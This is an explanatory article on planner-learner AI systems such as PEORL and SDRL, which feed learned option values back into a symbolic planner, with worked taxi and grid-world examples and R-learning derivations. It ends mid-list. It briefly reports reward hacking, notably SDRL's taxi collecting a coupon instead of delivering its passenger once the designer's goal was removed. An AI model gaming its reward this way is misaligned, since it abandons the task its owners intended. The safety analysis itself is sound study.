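# Planner-learner systems that revise symbolic plans from learned option values

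## What are planner-learner systems, and what is the worry about them?

A planner-learner system is a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a game character by combining two older techniques of artificial intelligence. A symbolic planner works out a sequence of high-level steps from a written description of the world. A reinforcement learner practises those steps by trial and error and records how much reward each one earns. Unlike other combinations of planning and learning, these systems return the records to the planner, which then searches for a sequence with a higher total. *PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018), short for planning, execution, observation and reinforcement learning, gave the approach the form on which later designs build. Experiments in this field mostly measure how much reward a system collects and how much practice it needs. They seldom address safety, so conclusions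 about safety have to come from the published equations and results.

### Learning to drive a taxi

One toy problem is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a taxi on a five-by-five grid. Four of the squares are coloured, one each in red, green, blue and yellow. The passenger's starting point and destination are each one of these four squares. The taxi has six actions: move one square north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. Each action loses 1 point, a delivery earns 20, and an attempt to pick up or put down in the wrong place loses 10. The problem is still a standard exercise. Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, the version in a free software library for testing learning programs, keeps Dietterich's map and point values and can end a trip after 200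 steps.

Reinforcement learning treats such a problem as a loop. At each step the program observes the state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The taxi's state has three parts: its square (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (the four coloured squares or the taxi itself) and the destination (four again), which makes 500 states. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the program can expect from following that policy from that state on. Suppose the passenger is three moves away and the destination is five moves beyond that. A perfect trip takes ten actions, eight moves plus a pick-up and a put-down, and earns 20 − 10 = 10 points, though one misplaced pick-up would reduce that total to zero.

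The program does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. Q-learning, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, call probably the most used method for the purpose, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, the learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If α = 0.5, γ = 1 (no discounting) and every table entry starts at zero, the first successful put-down earns 19 points (20 less 1 for the action) and its entry rises to 9.5. If the taxi next drives onto the same square, with the same passenger aboard, from a side it has not used before,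 the move loses 1 point but leads to a state now worth 9.5. The entry for that move therefore rises to 0.5 × (−1 + 9.5) = 4.25. In this way, information about the reward spreads backwards from the end of the trip, one square at a time.

That is slow. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the program keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. The taxi has 3,000 state-action pairs, which a computer gets through easily, but a physical robot has vastly more, and each trial takes real time. Yang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning often needs an unfeasibly large amount of experience.

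It helps to learn in bigger pieces called options, which are skills that last several steps. Formally, an option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the skill may start, π is the policy that the program follows while the skill runs, and β gives, for each state, the probability that the skill ends there. Dietterich divides the taxi's job into two main skills, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate. Get may start when the passenger is not in the taxi. It drives to the passenger and picks them up, and its β is 1 in the states where the passenger is aboard and 0 elsewhere. A learner that chooses between Get and Put makes two decisions per trip instead of ten. However, a fixed set of skills may rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues describe a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where an odd push and jiggle would have worked.

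### Planning from a description

A symbolic planner starts from knowledge. Somebody writes an action model, a description of what each high-level action requires and what it changes. The model refers to fluents, which are properties of the world that actions can change, such as the taxi's position or whether the passenger is aboard. Yang and colleagues write their models in a logical notation called BC. A simplified model of picking up might contain these lines:

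- pickup **causes** aboard
- **nonexecutable** pickup **if** taxi and passenger are on different squares
- **inertial** aboard

The first line gives the effect of the action and the second its precondition. The third keeps the passenger aboard until some action changes that, so the author doesn't have to list everything each action leaves unchanged. A planning problem consists of the model, a starting state and a goal. The goal is a condition on the final state, here "the passenger is at the destination", and a plan is any sequence of permitted actions that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal. A common method looks for a plan of one step, then of two, and so on, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one.

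A planner needs no practice, but it works only from its model. When Yang and colleagues compared several programs on the ordinary taxi-grid task, a pure planner collected the most reward, because the shortest trip also earned the most. They then offered 30 points for a delivery that had passed through the square (4,4). The model had a fluent recording whether the taxi had visited that square, but no information about the bonus. Across ten random starting arrangements, the pure planner never went there.

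The learners in the comparison missed the bonus too, and their scores varied more, because a learner finds out about misplaced pick-ups by making them. A learner also has no task apart from its reward, so if the reward has a loophole, exploiting it counts as good behaviour. The 2023 paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists such "reward hacking" among the things AI agents have done that nobody anticipated.

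### Feeding learned values back

Planner-learner systems combine a symbolic planner with a learner so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. The planner first produces a plan that reaches the goal. The program carries out each action in the plan with a matching option, and the learner practises that option and updates a value for how much reward it yields from the state where it started. These values go into the planner's action model. The planner adds them up along candidate plans and looks for one with a higher total than the last. The program executes that plan, and the cycle repeats until the planner finds no better one. Untried actions start with very high values, so plans containing them score well and the program tries them.

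*Planning in Action Language BC while Learning Action Costs for Mobile Robots* (Khandelwal, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described a simpler version of the loop four years before PEORL. Fangkai Yang, the second author, later led the PEORL paper. A Segway robot at the University of Texas at Austin had to collect everyone's outgoing mail, but it did not need to visit every office because some people had passed their mail to colleagues. If its sensors showed that an action had failed, it planned again from where it was.

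A planner that only counts steps cannot choose between plans of equal length. In the paper's worked example the robot could leave a laboratory by either of two doors. Both ways took the same number of steps, though one was plainly quicker. The team therefore gave every action a cost, which stood for the time it took. Most costs were fixed (1 for greeting a person or collecting mail, 5 for going through a door), but the robot learned the cost of driving from one door to another. After each successful drive it updated its estimate:

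new cost = (1 − α) × old cost + α × measured time

With α at 0.5, each estimate moved halfway towards the latest measurement. The first estimates were far below the true times, so untried routes looked fast and the robot tested them. Khandelwal and colleagues point out a weakness in this method, which is that once a plan's estimated time rises above that of the current best plan, the planner never goes back to it, even if the route later becomes faster.

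In a simulated building with 20 rooms and 25 doors, three people held all the mail, so there were six possible orders for visiting them. By the 17th run, the estimates were good enough for the planner to settle on the quickest order. On the real robot, in a smaller area with five rooms and eight doors, this took until the 12th run. In simulation, the planner had one minute per plan and did not always finish. In run 24, the robot followed a slower order, although a better one was already available according to the estimates.

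In this system, learning changed only the robot's route and left the goal as the designers had written it. Unnecessary actions never improved a plan, because every action took time and plans were judged only on time. PEORL also kept the designer's goal, but it replaced costs with values learned from reward, which can be positive. A detour can therefore improve a plan if it earns enough reward, and PEORL's taxi learned to take the detour through (4,4).

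### A limit that the learner can rewrite

In several older combinations of planning and learning, the planner supplied its plans once and the learner worked within them. If no plan can contain a pick-up on an empty square, for example, the taxi will not attempt one, whatever the rewards. PEORL keeps this protection, and its taxi never incurred the 10-point penalty.

The protection covers only what the action model forbids, though. Within the model, learned values now influence which plan comes next, and that plan determines what the learner practises. The worry is that after enough rounds the plan no longer restrains the pursuit of reward and is only a result of it. In a small published example, *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) removed the designer's goal from PEORL and kept only the requirement that the score improve. Once the reward for a delivery had fallen far enough, the taxi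 collected a coupon instead of delivering the passenger. The paper counts this as a success, which it was in terms of reward.

Planner-learner systems also have an advantage: a plan made of named skills is much easier to read than a table of values or a neural network. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow and correct a robot's decisions at the level of "reach the stairs", which they could hardly do at the level of the forces at its joints. But people who can read the current plan may still not know what the next one will be.

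For these systems, predictability means that second ability, which is how well an observer who knows the action model and the goal can say in advance what the system will do. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar definition, in which a plan is more predictable when the observer sees fewer ways to complete it. The paper distinguishes this from whether the plan matches what the observer expected and whether the behaviour reveals an unknown goal. Suppose the taxi is two columns and two rows from its destination, with no walls in between, so that there are six shortest routes. Someone who knows the goal, and that the taxi takes a shortest route, can be sure where it will stop and that it will need four moves, but not which route it will take. If the taxi's first two moves are both east, only one route is left.

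Learned values add to what the observer has to know. Anyone with the mail robot's action model and goal could have listed the six visiting orders. They would also have needed the robot's current time estimates to pick the right one, and for run 24 even those would have led them to the wrong order.

How much this matters depends on what one needs to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* focuses mainly on outcomes such as success and safety, and accepts that predicting the full behaviour is often unnecessary. By that standard, it does not matter which of six routes a taxi takes if all of them get the passenger to the destination, but it is a serious problem if the taxi might not get there. The paper also argues that predictability should come before performance, partly because people cannot effectively control a system whose behaviour they cannot anticipate.

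The other half of the worry is unbounded optimization, which means seeking an ever higher score with no preset level at which the search ends. "Bounded" can refer to a limit on means, such as the rule against picking up on an empty square, or to a level of success that counts as enough. If the designers accept any delivery worth at least 5 points, the ten-action trip, worth 10 points, ends the search even if a better trip exists.

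A system can have one of these bounds without the other. A taxi that obeys every rule in its action model but must always beat its last score has limited means and no sufficient level. If a taxi may stop at 5 points but can do anything to get them, it has a sufficient level, but it could do a good deal of damage on the way. PEORL's notation can express both kinds of bound. Its goal consists of a required final state and a condition of the form "quality ≥ n", where quality is the sum of the learned values along the plan and n is a whole number that a designer could fix in advance. Instead, the learning loop changes this condition after every round to require that the next plan score higher than the one just executed. The loop can end only when the planner finds no plan with a higher score, and no designer has decided beforehand what that final score will be.

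## How does a learned value change the plan?

PEORL adds a learned value to the planner's description of the world, in the same notation as a statement such as "the door is open." The planner gets no other information about rewards.

### Values as statements in the action model

*Action Language BC* (Lee, Lifschitz and Yang, 2013) introduced the notation, BC, by merging two older languages for describing actions. PEORL relies in particular on BC's defaults, which are statements that hold unless something else in the description contradicts them. For example, a passenger stays aboard by default until some action changes that. Lee and colleagues give another example, a leaking container that holds 10 units of liquid and loses 3 at every time step. The default produces the amounts 10, 7, 4 and 1. If somebody then fills the container, that action overrides the default for one step, the amount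 returns to 10, and the leak resumes.

Yang and colleagues add four kinds of statement to an ordinary action model:

- s **if** A₁, …, Aₙ. This gives the name s to the symbolic state in which the fluents have the values A₁ to Aₙ.
- **default** ρ(s, a) = INF. The gain value ρ for taking action a in state s is a very large number, INF, unless the model contains another value for it.
- a **causes** quality = C + Z **if** s, ρ(s, a) = Z, quality = C. If the running total so far is C, and action a has the gain value Z in state s, the action changes the total to C + Z. The total starts at 0, and its final amount is the plan quality.
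- ρ(s, a) = z. This is a learned fact. The model contains none at the start, and the learner supplies them.

Suppose the taxi has never driven north from a certain square. The move then has the default value, INF, which is added to the score of any plan that contains it. Once the program has practised the move and recorded a value of −1, that value overrides the default, and the move lowers a plan's score by 1. The rest of the model stays the same.

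Khandelwal and colleagues' mail robot kept its learned costs in a separate module, which the solver queried during planning. PEORL writes its learned values into the model, so the planner handles them with the same rules it applies to doors and passengers.

### How the solver finds a plan

PEORL translates the model into a logic program and passes it to an answer set solver, a general-purpose program that searches for collections of statements, called answer sets, that fit all the rules in the logic program. In the translation by Lee and colleagues, every fluent and action carries a time stamp, and each answer set of the l-step program describes one possible history of l steps. For three toy blocks on a table and zero steps, the solver returns 13 answer sets, one for each way of arranging the blocks. If the rules also fix the starting state and the goal, every answer set is a plan.

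Ordinary answer set solvers are poor at arithmetic over large ranges of numbers, so PEORL uses the solver clingcon. *Clingcon* (Banbara, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2017) describes the solver's third version, which combines logical rules with whole-number variables and linear constraints such as x < 7. In PEORL, a constraint at each step sets the new quality to the previous quality plus the action's gain value. The goal adds a constraint on the final quality, so a single search can find a plan that is both valid and high-scoring.

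This choice of solver has two consequences that Yang and colleagues do not discuss. *FLINGO* (2026), a later paper on whole-number constraints in answer set programming, points out that clingcon's numbers lie between a fixed minimum and maximum. INF must therefore be a large finite number. Learned values are usually fractions, so the program also has to round them or scale them up before passing them to the solver. If it rounds to the nearest point, the planner cannot distinguish two plans whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

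### From a planned step to a practised skill

A plan only names actions, and something has to carry them out. Yang and colleagues explain this part of PEORL with an agent on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent has to reach the square (9,10), which it can enter only from (9,9), through a door. It must activate the door before it can push it open. From (9,8), a plan has four steps:

1. Move east to (9,9).
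2. Activate the door.
3. Push the door open.
4. Move east to (9,10).

PEORL matches each step of a plan with an option. The option may start only in the symbolic state where the step starts, and it always ends when the agent reaches the state the step is meant to produce. The option for "push", for example, starts when the agent is at (9,9) with the door active but closed, and it ends when the door is open. A plan of four steps becomes a fixed sequence of four options, and a new plan may bring new options to practise. Yang and colleagues present this as a way of discovering options, since nobody has to list them beforehand.

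The agent learns how to perform each skill. Moving is a single low-level action, but to push the door the agent must choose a force, a whole number from 0 to 60, and only forces from 20 to 39 can succeed. To activate the door, it must grab the knob with a suitable force and then turn it clockwise. An agent that chose at random would push successfully about one time in three and activate the door about one time in six.

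The learner uses R-learning to keep values at both levels. While an option runs, the learner updates the values of the low-level actions. When the option ends, the learner updates the gain value of the whole option from the total reward collected during the run. Only this gain value goes to the planner, whose model doesn't include forces or knobs. If the agent keeps pushing too hard, the planner receives only a low value for "push" in that state.

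### The planning and learning loop

Of the two parts of PEORL's goal, the required final state comes from the designer, and the condition on quality is empty at the start. In plain words, the published algorithm runs as follows:

```
facts ← none
quality condition ← none
plan ← none

repeat:
    previous plan ← plan
    plan ← solver(starting state,
                  required final state,
                  quality condition,
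                  action model + facts)

    if the solver finds no plan:
        return previous plan

    for each step in plan:
        run the matching option until it ends,
            updating the values of its low-level actions
        update the gain value of the option

    score ← sum of the gain values along plan
    quality condition ← "quality > score"
    facts ← facts, with the new gain values written in
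```

The quality condition, or quality bound, requires a new plan to score strictly higher than the one the agent just executed. With whole-number scores, "greater than 12" means "at least 13". If the bound allowed equal scores, the solver could return the same plan, and the loop might repeat it forever.

When the program finds no plan that meets both parts of the goal, it returns the plan it executed last. In practice, such a plan may exist, but the solver ran out of time before finding it. In a robot experiment that used PEORL for comparison, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2018, *Integrating Task-Motion Planning with Reinforcement Learning for Robust Decision Making*) stopped every call to the solver after five seconds and kept the current best plan if the solver had found nothing better.

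The original listing contains one other unclear instruction, which is to "take ε probability" to solve the planning problem. Here ε is an exploration probability, but Yang and colleagues do not explain what the program does otherwise.

### An example with two routes

Consider an invented taxi task with rewards like PEORL's. The passenger is already aboard. Each move loses 1 point and a delivery earns 20, or 30 if the taxi has passed through a bonus square on the way. There are two routes:

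- The direct route takes 8 moves and earns 20 − 8 = 12 points.
- The detour through the bonus square takes 12 moves and earns 30 − 12 = 18 points.

Both routes begin with the same three moves. Let INF be 1,000, and assume for simplicity that after one trial, each action's gain value equals the reward it earned. The action model has a fluent that becomes true when the taxi visits the bonus square, but no information about the bonus itself.

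| Pass | Quality bound | Score of direct route | Score of detour | Plan executed | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9,000 | 13,000 | direct route | 8 moves at −1, delivery at 20 |
| 2 | more than 12 | 12 | 9,997 | detour | 9 moves at −1, delivery after the bonus square at 30 |
| 3 | more than 18 | 12 | 18 | none (the loop returns the detour) | none |

On the first pass, every action is untried and has a default value of 1,000, so the direct route's nine actions score 9,000 and the detour's thirteen score 13,000. The solver still picks the direct route, because it finds short plans first and, with no quality bound yet, accepts any plan that delivers the passenger. After the trip, learned values replace the defaults for those nine actions. The direct route's score falls to 12, and the quality bound now rules it out.

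The detour now has three known moves, worth −3 together, and ten untried actions worth 10,000. The taxi therefore tries it, although the planner has no prior information that the detour might be worthwhile. After this second trip, the detour's score drops to 18. Neither route can score above 18, so the solver finds no better plan and the program returns the detour.

The planner needs the fluent for the bonus square to connect the extra 10 points with the detour. With the fluent, delivering the passenger after visiting the square and delivering the passenger without visiting it happen in different symbolic states, so each delivery has its own gain value. Without it, the two deliveries would share one value, which would depend on which trip came last.

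The bound can fall, because it compares the next plan with the last one, which may not be the best so far. Suppose the example has a third route, with 10 moves and no bonus, worth 20 − 10 = 10 points. After the direct route, the solver finds this one before the detour because it is shorter, and its untried moves give it a high score. The taxi drives it and earns 10, so the bound falls from "more than 12" to "more than 10". The direct route now qualifies again, and the taxi drives it a second time before trying the detour. The bound has gone from 12 to 10, back to 12, and then to 18.

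### How high the default has to be

Lyu and colleagues, who adopted the high default in SDRL, describe it as optimistic. The planner treats whatever the agent has not tried as excellent until experience corrects it. How high the default must be depends on the plans being compared. In the two-route example, the detour's score on the second pass is −3 plus ten times the default, and the taxi tries the detour only if this exceeds 12. A default of 2 gives 17, which is enough, but with a default of 1 the score is 7, and the loop would stop after one trip and return the worse route.

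A very high default avoids this mistake, but it also makes the agent try actions that any person would recognise as pointless. As long as INF outweighs everything else in a plan, one untried action is enough to put the plan over any bound. Yang and colleagues do not say so, but the published laws imply that the loop cannot end while the solver can still find a plan that reaches the goal and contains an action the agent has never tried in that state, so the agent has to sample all such actions.

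Jiang and colleagues use a lower default in their system. The default value of driving to a door is the negative of the straight-line distance to it. No path is shorter than a straight line, so the estimate is still optimistic and does not cause the planner to overlook a good route. But a door at the far end of the building starts with a low value, so the robot does not have to drive there to learn that the trip is long.

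The last line of the published algorithm sets the facts to the values from the latest plan only. Taken literally, this discards everything learned from earlier plans, so the default applies to those actions again. In the two-route example, whichever route the taxi had not just driven would score in the thousands, and the program would alternate between the two forever. PEORL's experiments did settle on final plans, so presumably the program kept the older facts and overwrote only those for which it had a newer value. The pseudocode above follows this reading.

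### What learning cannot change

Each pass of the loop rewrites only the learned facts and the quality bound. The designer's starting state, required final state, and laws about the preconditions and effects of actions do not change. The learned facts appear only in the law that adds up quality, so a gain value can make a valid plan more or less attractive but cannot make an invalid plan valid. For example, giving a value of a million to driving through a wall would have no effect, because no valid plan contains that step.

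Learning affects which valid plan the solver returns, but the set of valid plans stays the same on every pass. This strictly limits the means the system can use, because no amount of reward can make an invalid plan valid. The limit follows from how Yang and colleagues define the system, though they do not present it as a safety property.

The fixed final state gives a similar guarantee about the plan's goal. Lyu and colleagues also ran PEORL on the taxi tasks in which SDRL learned to leave the passenger for a coupon. PEORL continued to deliver the passenger because a plan without a delivery did not meet its goal. Lyu and colleagues consider this an unnecessary restriction on exploration, but it makes the system usable for an owner who wants passengers delivered.

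Both guarantees depend on what the designer wrote, which the loop cannot correct. For example, the law for pushing the door printed in the PEORL paper requires the agent to be at (9,10), on the far side of the door, but the paper's own plan has the agent push from (9,9). This is evidently a misprint. If the program had contained the same error, no plan could have opened the door, the solver would have returned nothing on the first pass, and no learned value could have helped.

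Omissions have the opposite effect, because the agent can explore whatever the laws do not forbid. Yang and colleagues explain that the agent has to find a force that opens the door without damaging it, but the model of the door contains no statement about force. Nothing in the plan therefore prevents the agent from trying a force of 60 while it learns.

### The taxi experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PEORL on two versions of the taxi task. Actions always succeeded, and the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination varied across ten random configurations. They compared four programs: ordinary Q-learning, hierarchical Q-learning with hand-written options, a plain planner that always took a shortest plan, and PEORL. PEORL gave each new observation a weight of one half when it updated the gain values.

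In the first version, which gave 20 points for a delivery, the plain planner did best throughout. PEORL started with the same shortest plans, then explored longer ones, and returned to the shortest after about 1,000 episodes (complete attempts at the task). Exploration didn't help in this task, and each longer trip lowered the score by a few points.

PEORL collected more reward than either learner, and its results varied much less. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower variation to the 10-point penalty for an improper pick-up or put-down, which PEORL never incurred. PEORL avoided the penalty because of its action model rather than its learning loop. The model excluded improper actions on the first trip, before PEORL had learned any values, and the plain planner avoided them in the same way.

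In the second version, visiting (4,4) raised the delivery reward from 20 points to 30, so a detour was worthwhile if it added fewer than ten moves. (A conference poster by Yang and colleagues instead lists 10 points for the delivery and 10 for a coupon at (4,4), which makes the bonus the same size.) Only PEORL found the bonus. It started with the shortest plans, reached (4,4) while trying longer ones, and settled on a route through that square.

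The two learners also missed the bonus, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they may have lacked information that PEORL had. The designers had given PEORL a fluent that recorded the visit to (4,4), and Yang and colleagues do not say whether the learners' states contained the same information. If they did not, a learner would have received sometimes 20 and sometimes 30 points for what appeared to be the same delivery. The experiment shows that PEORL can find a reward that depends on a property already in its action model, but not that it could have worked out for itself that the property mattered.

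### The Grid World experiment

In the other test, Yang and colleagues used the grid with the door and placed bumpers on the way. The agent lost 30 or 15 points for entering a square with a bumper, depending on its colour, and 1 point for entering any other square. It lost 10 points for each failed attempt to grab the knob or push the door. The agent started from one of several marked squares in the first column, and the experiment ran for 1,000 episodes. The action model included neither the bumpers nor the right force, so the agent could learn about them only from reward.

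This time the plain planner did worst. Its shortest plans ran into the bumpers, and it could not learn to handle the door better. It replanned after failures and eventually got through, but it made the same kinds of mistakes in later episodes. PEORL learned routes around the bumpers and a reliable way to activate and push the door, and it came to fail much less often during execution. It also did better than Q-learning, with less variation. Yang and colleagues say that PEORL made quick progress at the door because the plan brings the agent to (9,9), where learning to push is a small, separate task.

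When the agent learned low gain values for moves into the bumpers, the plan changed and the agent took another route. Practice with the door changed the option instead, so the plan could keep the same two steps, "activate" and "push".

In the taxi task, the action model ruled out improper pick-ups, so PEORL never attempted one. Here the model allowed bumping and pushing too hard, so PEORL had to learn from the penalties to avoid them. The high default value encouraged the first attempts, because an untried move onto a bumper had the same value as any other untried move. A designer who knew where the bumpers were could have ruled out moves onto them with one **nonexecutable** line per bumper.

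### Small worlds and a larger one

These results come from very small problems. The taxi task has 500 states, or 1,000 if the state also records whether the taxi has visited (4,4), and Grid World has at most 1,200 symbolic states (400 squares, with the door inactive, active or open). The taxi's actions are deterministic. In Grid World, the uncertainty comes mostly from the agent not knowing the right force, since Yang and colleagues describe no random failures once the force is right. They support their comparisons with learning curves rather than statistical tests, and they leave open whether their form of R-learning always converges to the best values.

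Jiang and colleagues tried the same kind of loop in a more realistic setting, a simulated office with 30 regions and 12 doors. A robot had to enter a room with three closed doors, and its reward was the negative of the time it took. One door took 60 seconds on average to open and the others took 20 each, with random variation. The robot did not know these times beforehand. Jiang and colleagues ran each program 50 times, with 40 episodes per run.

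In the first two episodes, PEORL tried the plans with the fewest actions, which went straight to one of two doors, and its results varied little. The variation then rose sharply as the robot began to execute many plans that were logically valid but far slower. In this domain, some valid plans send the robot across the map before it turns towards the room. Untried actions counted as small losses of 1 to 3 points rather than having an enormous default value, but even this was optimistic when getting through a door could take a minute. PEORL eventually settled on the route that was fastest in practice, which took about 81 seconds on average. Jiang and colleagues warn that executing so many poor plans first would be expensive and possibly dangerous on a real robot.

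## What do the learned values measure, and how can they mislead the planner?

PEORL's learner uses a variant of R-learning, in which an action's gain value depends on its reward and on numbers attached to the states before and after the action. The two-route example simplified this by treating the gain value as the reward alone.

### R-learning

Anton Schwartz introduced R-learning in 1993 for tasks that go on indefinitely, such as driving a taxi that gets a new passenger after every delivery. Total reward in such a task can grow without limit, so R-learning ranks policies by average reward per step instead. If every trip takes 10 steps and earns 10 points, the average is 1 point per step.

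The learner keeps a single number ρ, its estimate of the best average, and a table R(s, a), which records how much better or worse than average things go after action a in state s. After each step it makes two corrections:

R(s, a) ← (1 − α) R(s, a) + α [ r − ρ + max R(s′, a′) ]

ρ ← (1 − β) ρ + β [ r + max R(s′, a′) − max R(s, a′) ]

Here α and β are learning rates, and the learner makes the second correction only when it took the action with the highest R value. The first correction resembles Q-learning without a discount factor, except that it subtracts ρ from every reward. If ρ, the average reward, is 1 point per action, a move that earns −1 counts as −2, because it also takes time in which the learner would earn 1 point on average.

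When these values settle, ρ is the same everywhere and the best action in each state is the one with the highest R value. If the best action has an R value of 5 and another has 3, choosing the lower-valued action once loses 2 points in the long run. Mahadevan (1996) found in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* that R-learning could outperform Q-learning after careful tuning. But it was sensitive to how the program explored, and it could get stuck repeating an inferior cycle of states.

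### One gain value for each option

A planner has little use for a single average. If every action had the same gain value ρ, a plan of n steps would score nρ, and the planner could compare plans only by their length. Yang and colleagues therefore give every option its own gain value in every symbolic state. When option a takes the agent from s to s′ and collects a total reward of r on the way, the corrections are:

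R(s, a) ← (1 − α) R(s, a) + α [ r − ρ(s, a) + max R(s′, a′) ]

ρ(s, a) ← (1 − β) ρ(s, a) + β [ r + max R(s′, a′) − max R(s, a′) ]

This looks like a small change, but it reverses the roles of R and ρ. Suppose that the values have settled, so that further corrections change nothing, and write Φ(s) for the highest R value in state s. The second correction then gives

ρ(s, a) = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

and putting this into the first gives

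R(s, a) = r − [ r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + Φ(s′) = Φ(s).

Every option that the agent keeps practising in a state therefore ends up with the same R value, however good or bad the option is. The R table no longer ranks these options, and only their gain values differ. If outcomes are random, r and Φ(s′) stand for averages. Lyu and colleagues give the same two equations in the appendix to the SDRL paper.

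Any values of Φ satisfy the equations as long as the gain values are adjusted to match, although neither paper mentions this. For example, a plan might have two steps, a move that earns −1 and a delivery that earns 20. If Φ is zero everywhere, the gain values are −1 and 20, as in the two-route example. If Φ is 10 in the state between the two steps and zero elsewhere, the gain values are −1 + 10 = 9 and 20 − 10 = 10, which would make the move look almost as valuable as the delivery.

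The learning rates and the order of practice determine which Φ the learner reaches. Suppose the taxi practises only the delivery, all values start at zero, and α and β are both 0.5. The first delivery raises both R and ρ to 10, where they stay. If α is 0.25 instead, R settles near 6.7 and ρ near 13.3. Yang and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.01 and kept β at 0.5 in their taxi experiments, so the taxi could have learned different gain values for the same action depending on when it practised.

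### Adding the gain values along a plan

The planner uses sums of gain values, and these are more informative. For a plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and earns the rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the sum is

[ r₁ + Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + [ r₂ + Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + … + [ rₙ + Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁) ]

= r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The Φ of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. For instance, the move and the delivery add up to 19 in both versions.

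Plan quality is therefore the total reward plus a correction that depends only on the plan's start and end states. All candidate plans start in the same state. If they also end in the same state, the correction is the same for all of them, and the plan with the highest quality is the one with the most reward. This follows from the published equations, though Yang and colleagues do not state it. Comparisons between such plans are thus reliable once the values have settled, but a single gain value is not enough to determine what an option is worth.

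Plans that end in different states are harder to compare. In PEORL's taxi task, deliveries with and without the bonus end in different states, but this does no harm. The trip is over in both cases, so the taxi has nothing left to practise and Φ stays at zero. But suppose the agent can continue after the plan ends, and one plan earns 12 points and stops where Φ is 0, while another earns 5 points and stops where Φ is 10 because a further reward is within reach. The second plan scores 3 points more than the first, although it has earned 7 points less.

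The sums also leave out time. Yang and colleagues define the gain as a long-run average per step, but their planner adds up the reward for a whole trip. Suppose the bonus delivery in the two-route example is worth 27 points instead of 30, so the detour earns 15 points in 13 actions and the direct route earns 12 points in 9. The detour has the higher total, but if a new trip of the same kind always follows at once, the direct route is better because it earns 1.33 points per action, compared with 1.15 for the detour.

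### A better route can score lower

These results hold once the values have settled, but PEORL compares plans after every run. The same two routes show what can go wrong. To simplify the arithmetic, this example treats each route as one option that leads straight from the start to the delivery. The learner's R and ρ values all start at zero, α and β are both 0.5, and the planner uses the high default for any route the taxi has not tried.

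| After | R, direct | ρ, direct | R, detour | ρ, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first run of the direct route | 6 | 6 | 0 | untried |
| first run of the detour | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| second run of the direct route | 6 | 5.25 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| long practice of both | 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

After one run of each route, the detour scores 4.5 and the direct route scores 6, although the detour earned 3 more points. The taxi drove the direct route first, when Φ in the starting state was still zero, so the learner subtracted nothing from that route's reward. That run raised Φ to 6, which the learner then subtracted from the detour's reward.

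The quality bound is now "more than 4.5", so the planner chooses the direct route again. That route's score falls to 5.25, still higher than the detour's. The solver finds nothing better, so the loop ends with the worse route. One more run of the detour would have raised its score to 6, above the direct route's. With enough practice, the gain values settle at 3 and 6, and their difference equals the true difference in reward.

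This result is calculated from the printed algorithm; Yang and colleagues did not report it. It is the same if α is 1, the starting value in their taxi experiment. PEORL did find the bonus route in their experiment, so the program presumably practised each plan more often than the listing requires, or explored at random. Builders of such a system need to let the values settle before allowing the planner to stop.

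### SDRL's optimality theorem

Lyu and colleagues prove that if R-learning converges, the plan SDRL returns when its loop ends is optimal. They call a plan optimal if no other plan has a larger sum of the rewards given to the meta-controller, the part of SDRL that scores options.

The proof by Lyu and colleagues uses the cancellation above. When the loop ends, no plan scores higher than the returned one. Each plan's score is its total reward plus Φ(end) − Φ(start). All plans start in the same state, so the Φ(start) terms do not affect the comparison. Lyu and colleagues also assume that every plan ends in a state where no options are available, which removes the Φ(end) terms. The returned plan therefore has the largest total reward.

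The assumption suits a taxi whose trip ends with a delivery, but SDRL doesn't require a plan to end in any particular state. A plan that only collects the coupon leaves the taxi at (4,4), where it can keep driving under the usual rules of the taxi problem. Unless the program treats this as the end of the task, Φ need not be zero, and the last step of the proof fails. Lyu and colleagues do not discuss this case, though SDRL still found the best plan in their taxi experiment.

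The proof also requires R-learning to have converged for every option in every plan that the model permits, including plans the system abandoned after one run. In the table above, the loop stopped before the values had converged, so the theorem did not apply.

In the correction for R, PEORL takes the highest R value in the next state, while the formula printed in the SDRL paper takes it in the state where the option started. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the equations in SDRL's own appendix follow from PEORL's version, and SDRL's printed formula does not converge even in the simplest case. For a single delivery worth 20, with both learning rates at 0.5, R goes through 10, 15, 20 and 26.25 and keeps growing, while ρ drops below zero on the fifth run.

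### What later work has proved

Yang and colleagues left it open whether their form of R-learning converges to the best values. Later proofs concern a closely related method. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, went back to a single average for the whole task and multiplied it by the length of the option. When an option ends, their learner computes the error

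reward collected − L × (average reward) + max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)

where L is the estimated length of option o when it starts in state s. An option that takes 13 steps must therefore earn more than one that takes 9. With a long option, a small mistake in the average becomes a large error, so the learner divides each correction by L to keep the values stable.

Wan and colleagues gave a proof that this method finds the best average reward if three main conditions hold:

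- The learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.
- The program goes on trying every option, without end, in every state that keeps recurring.
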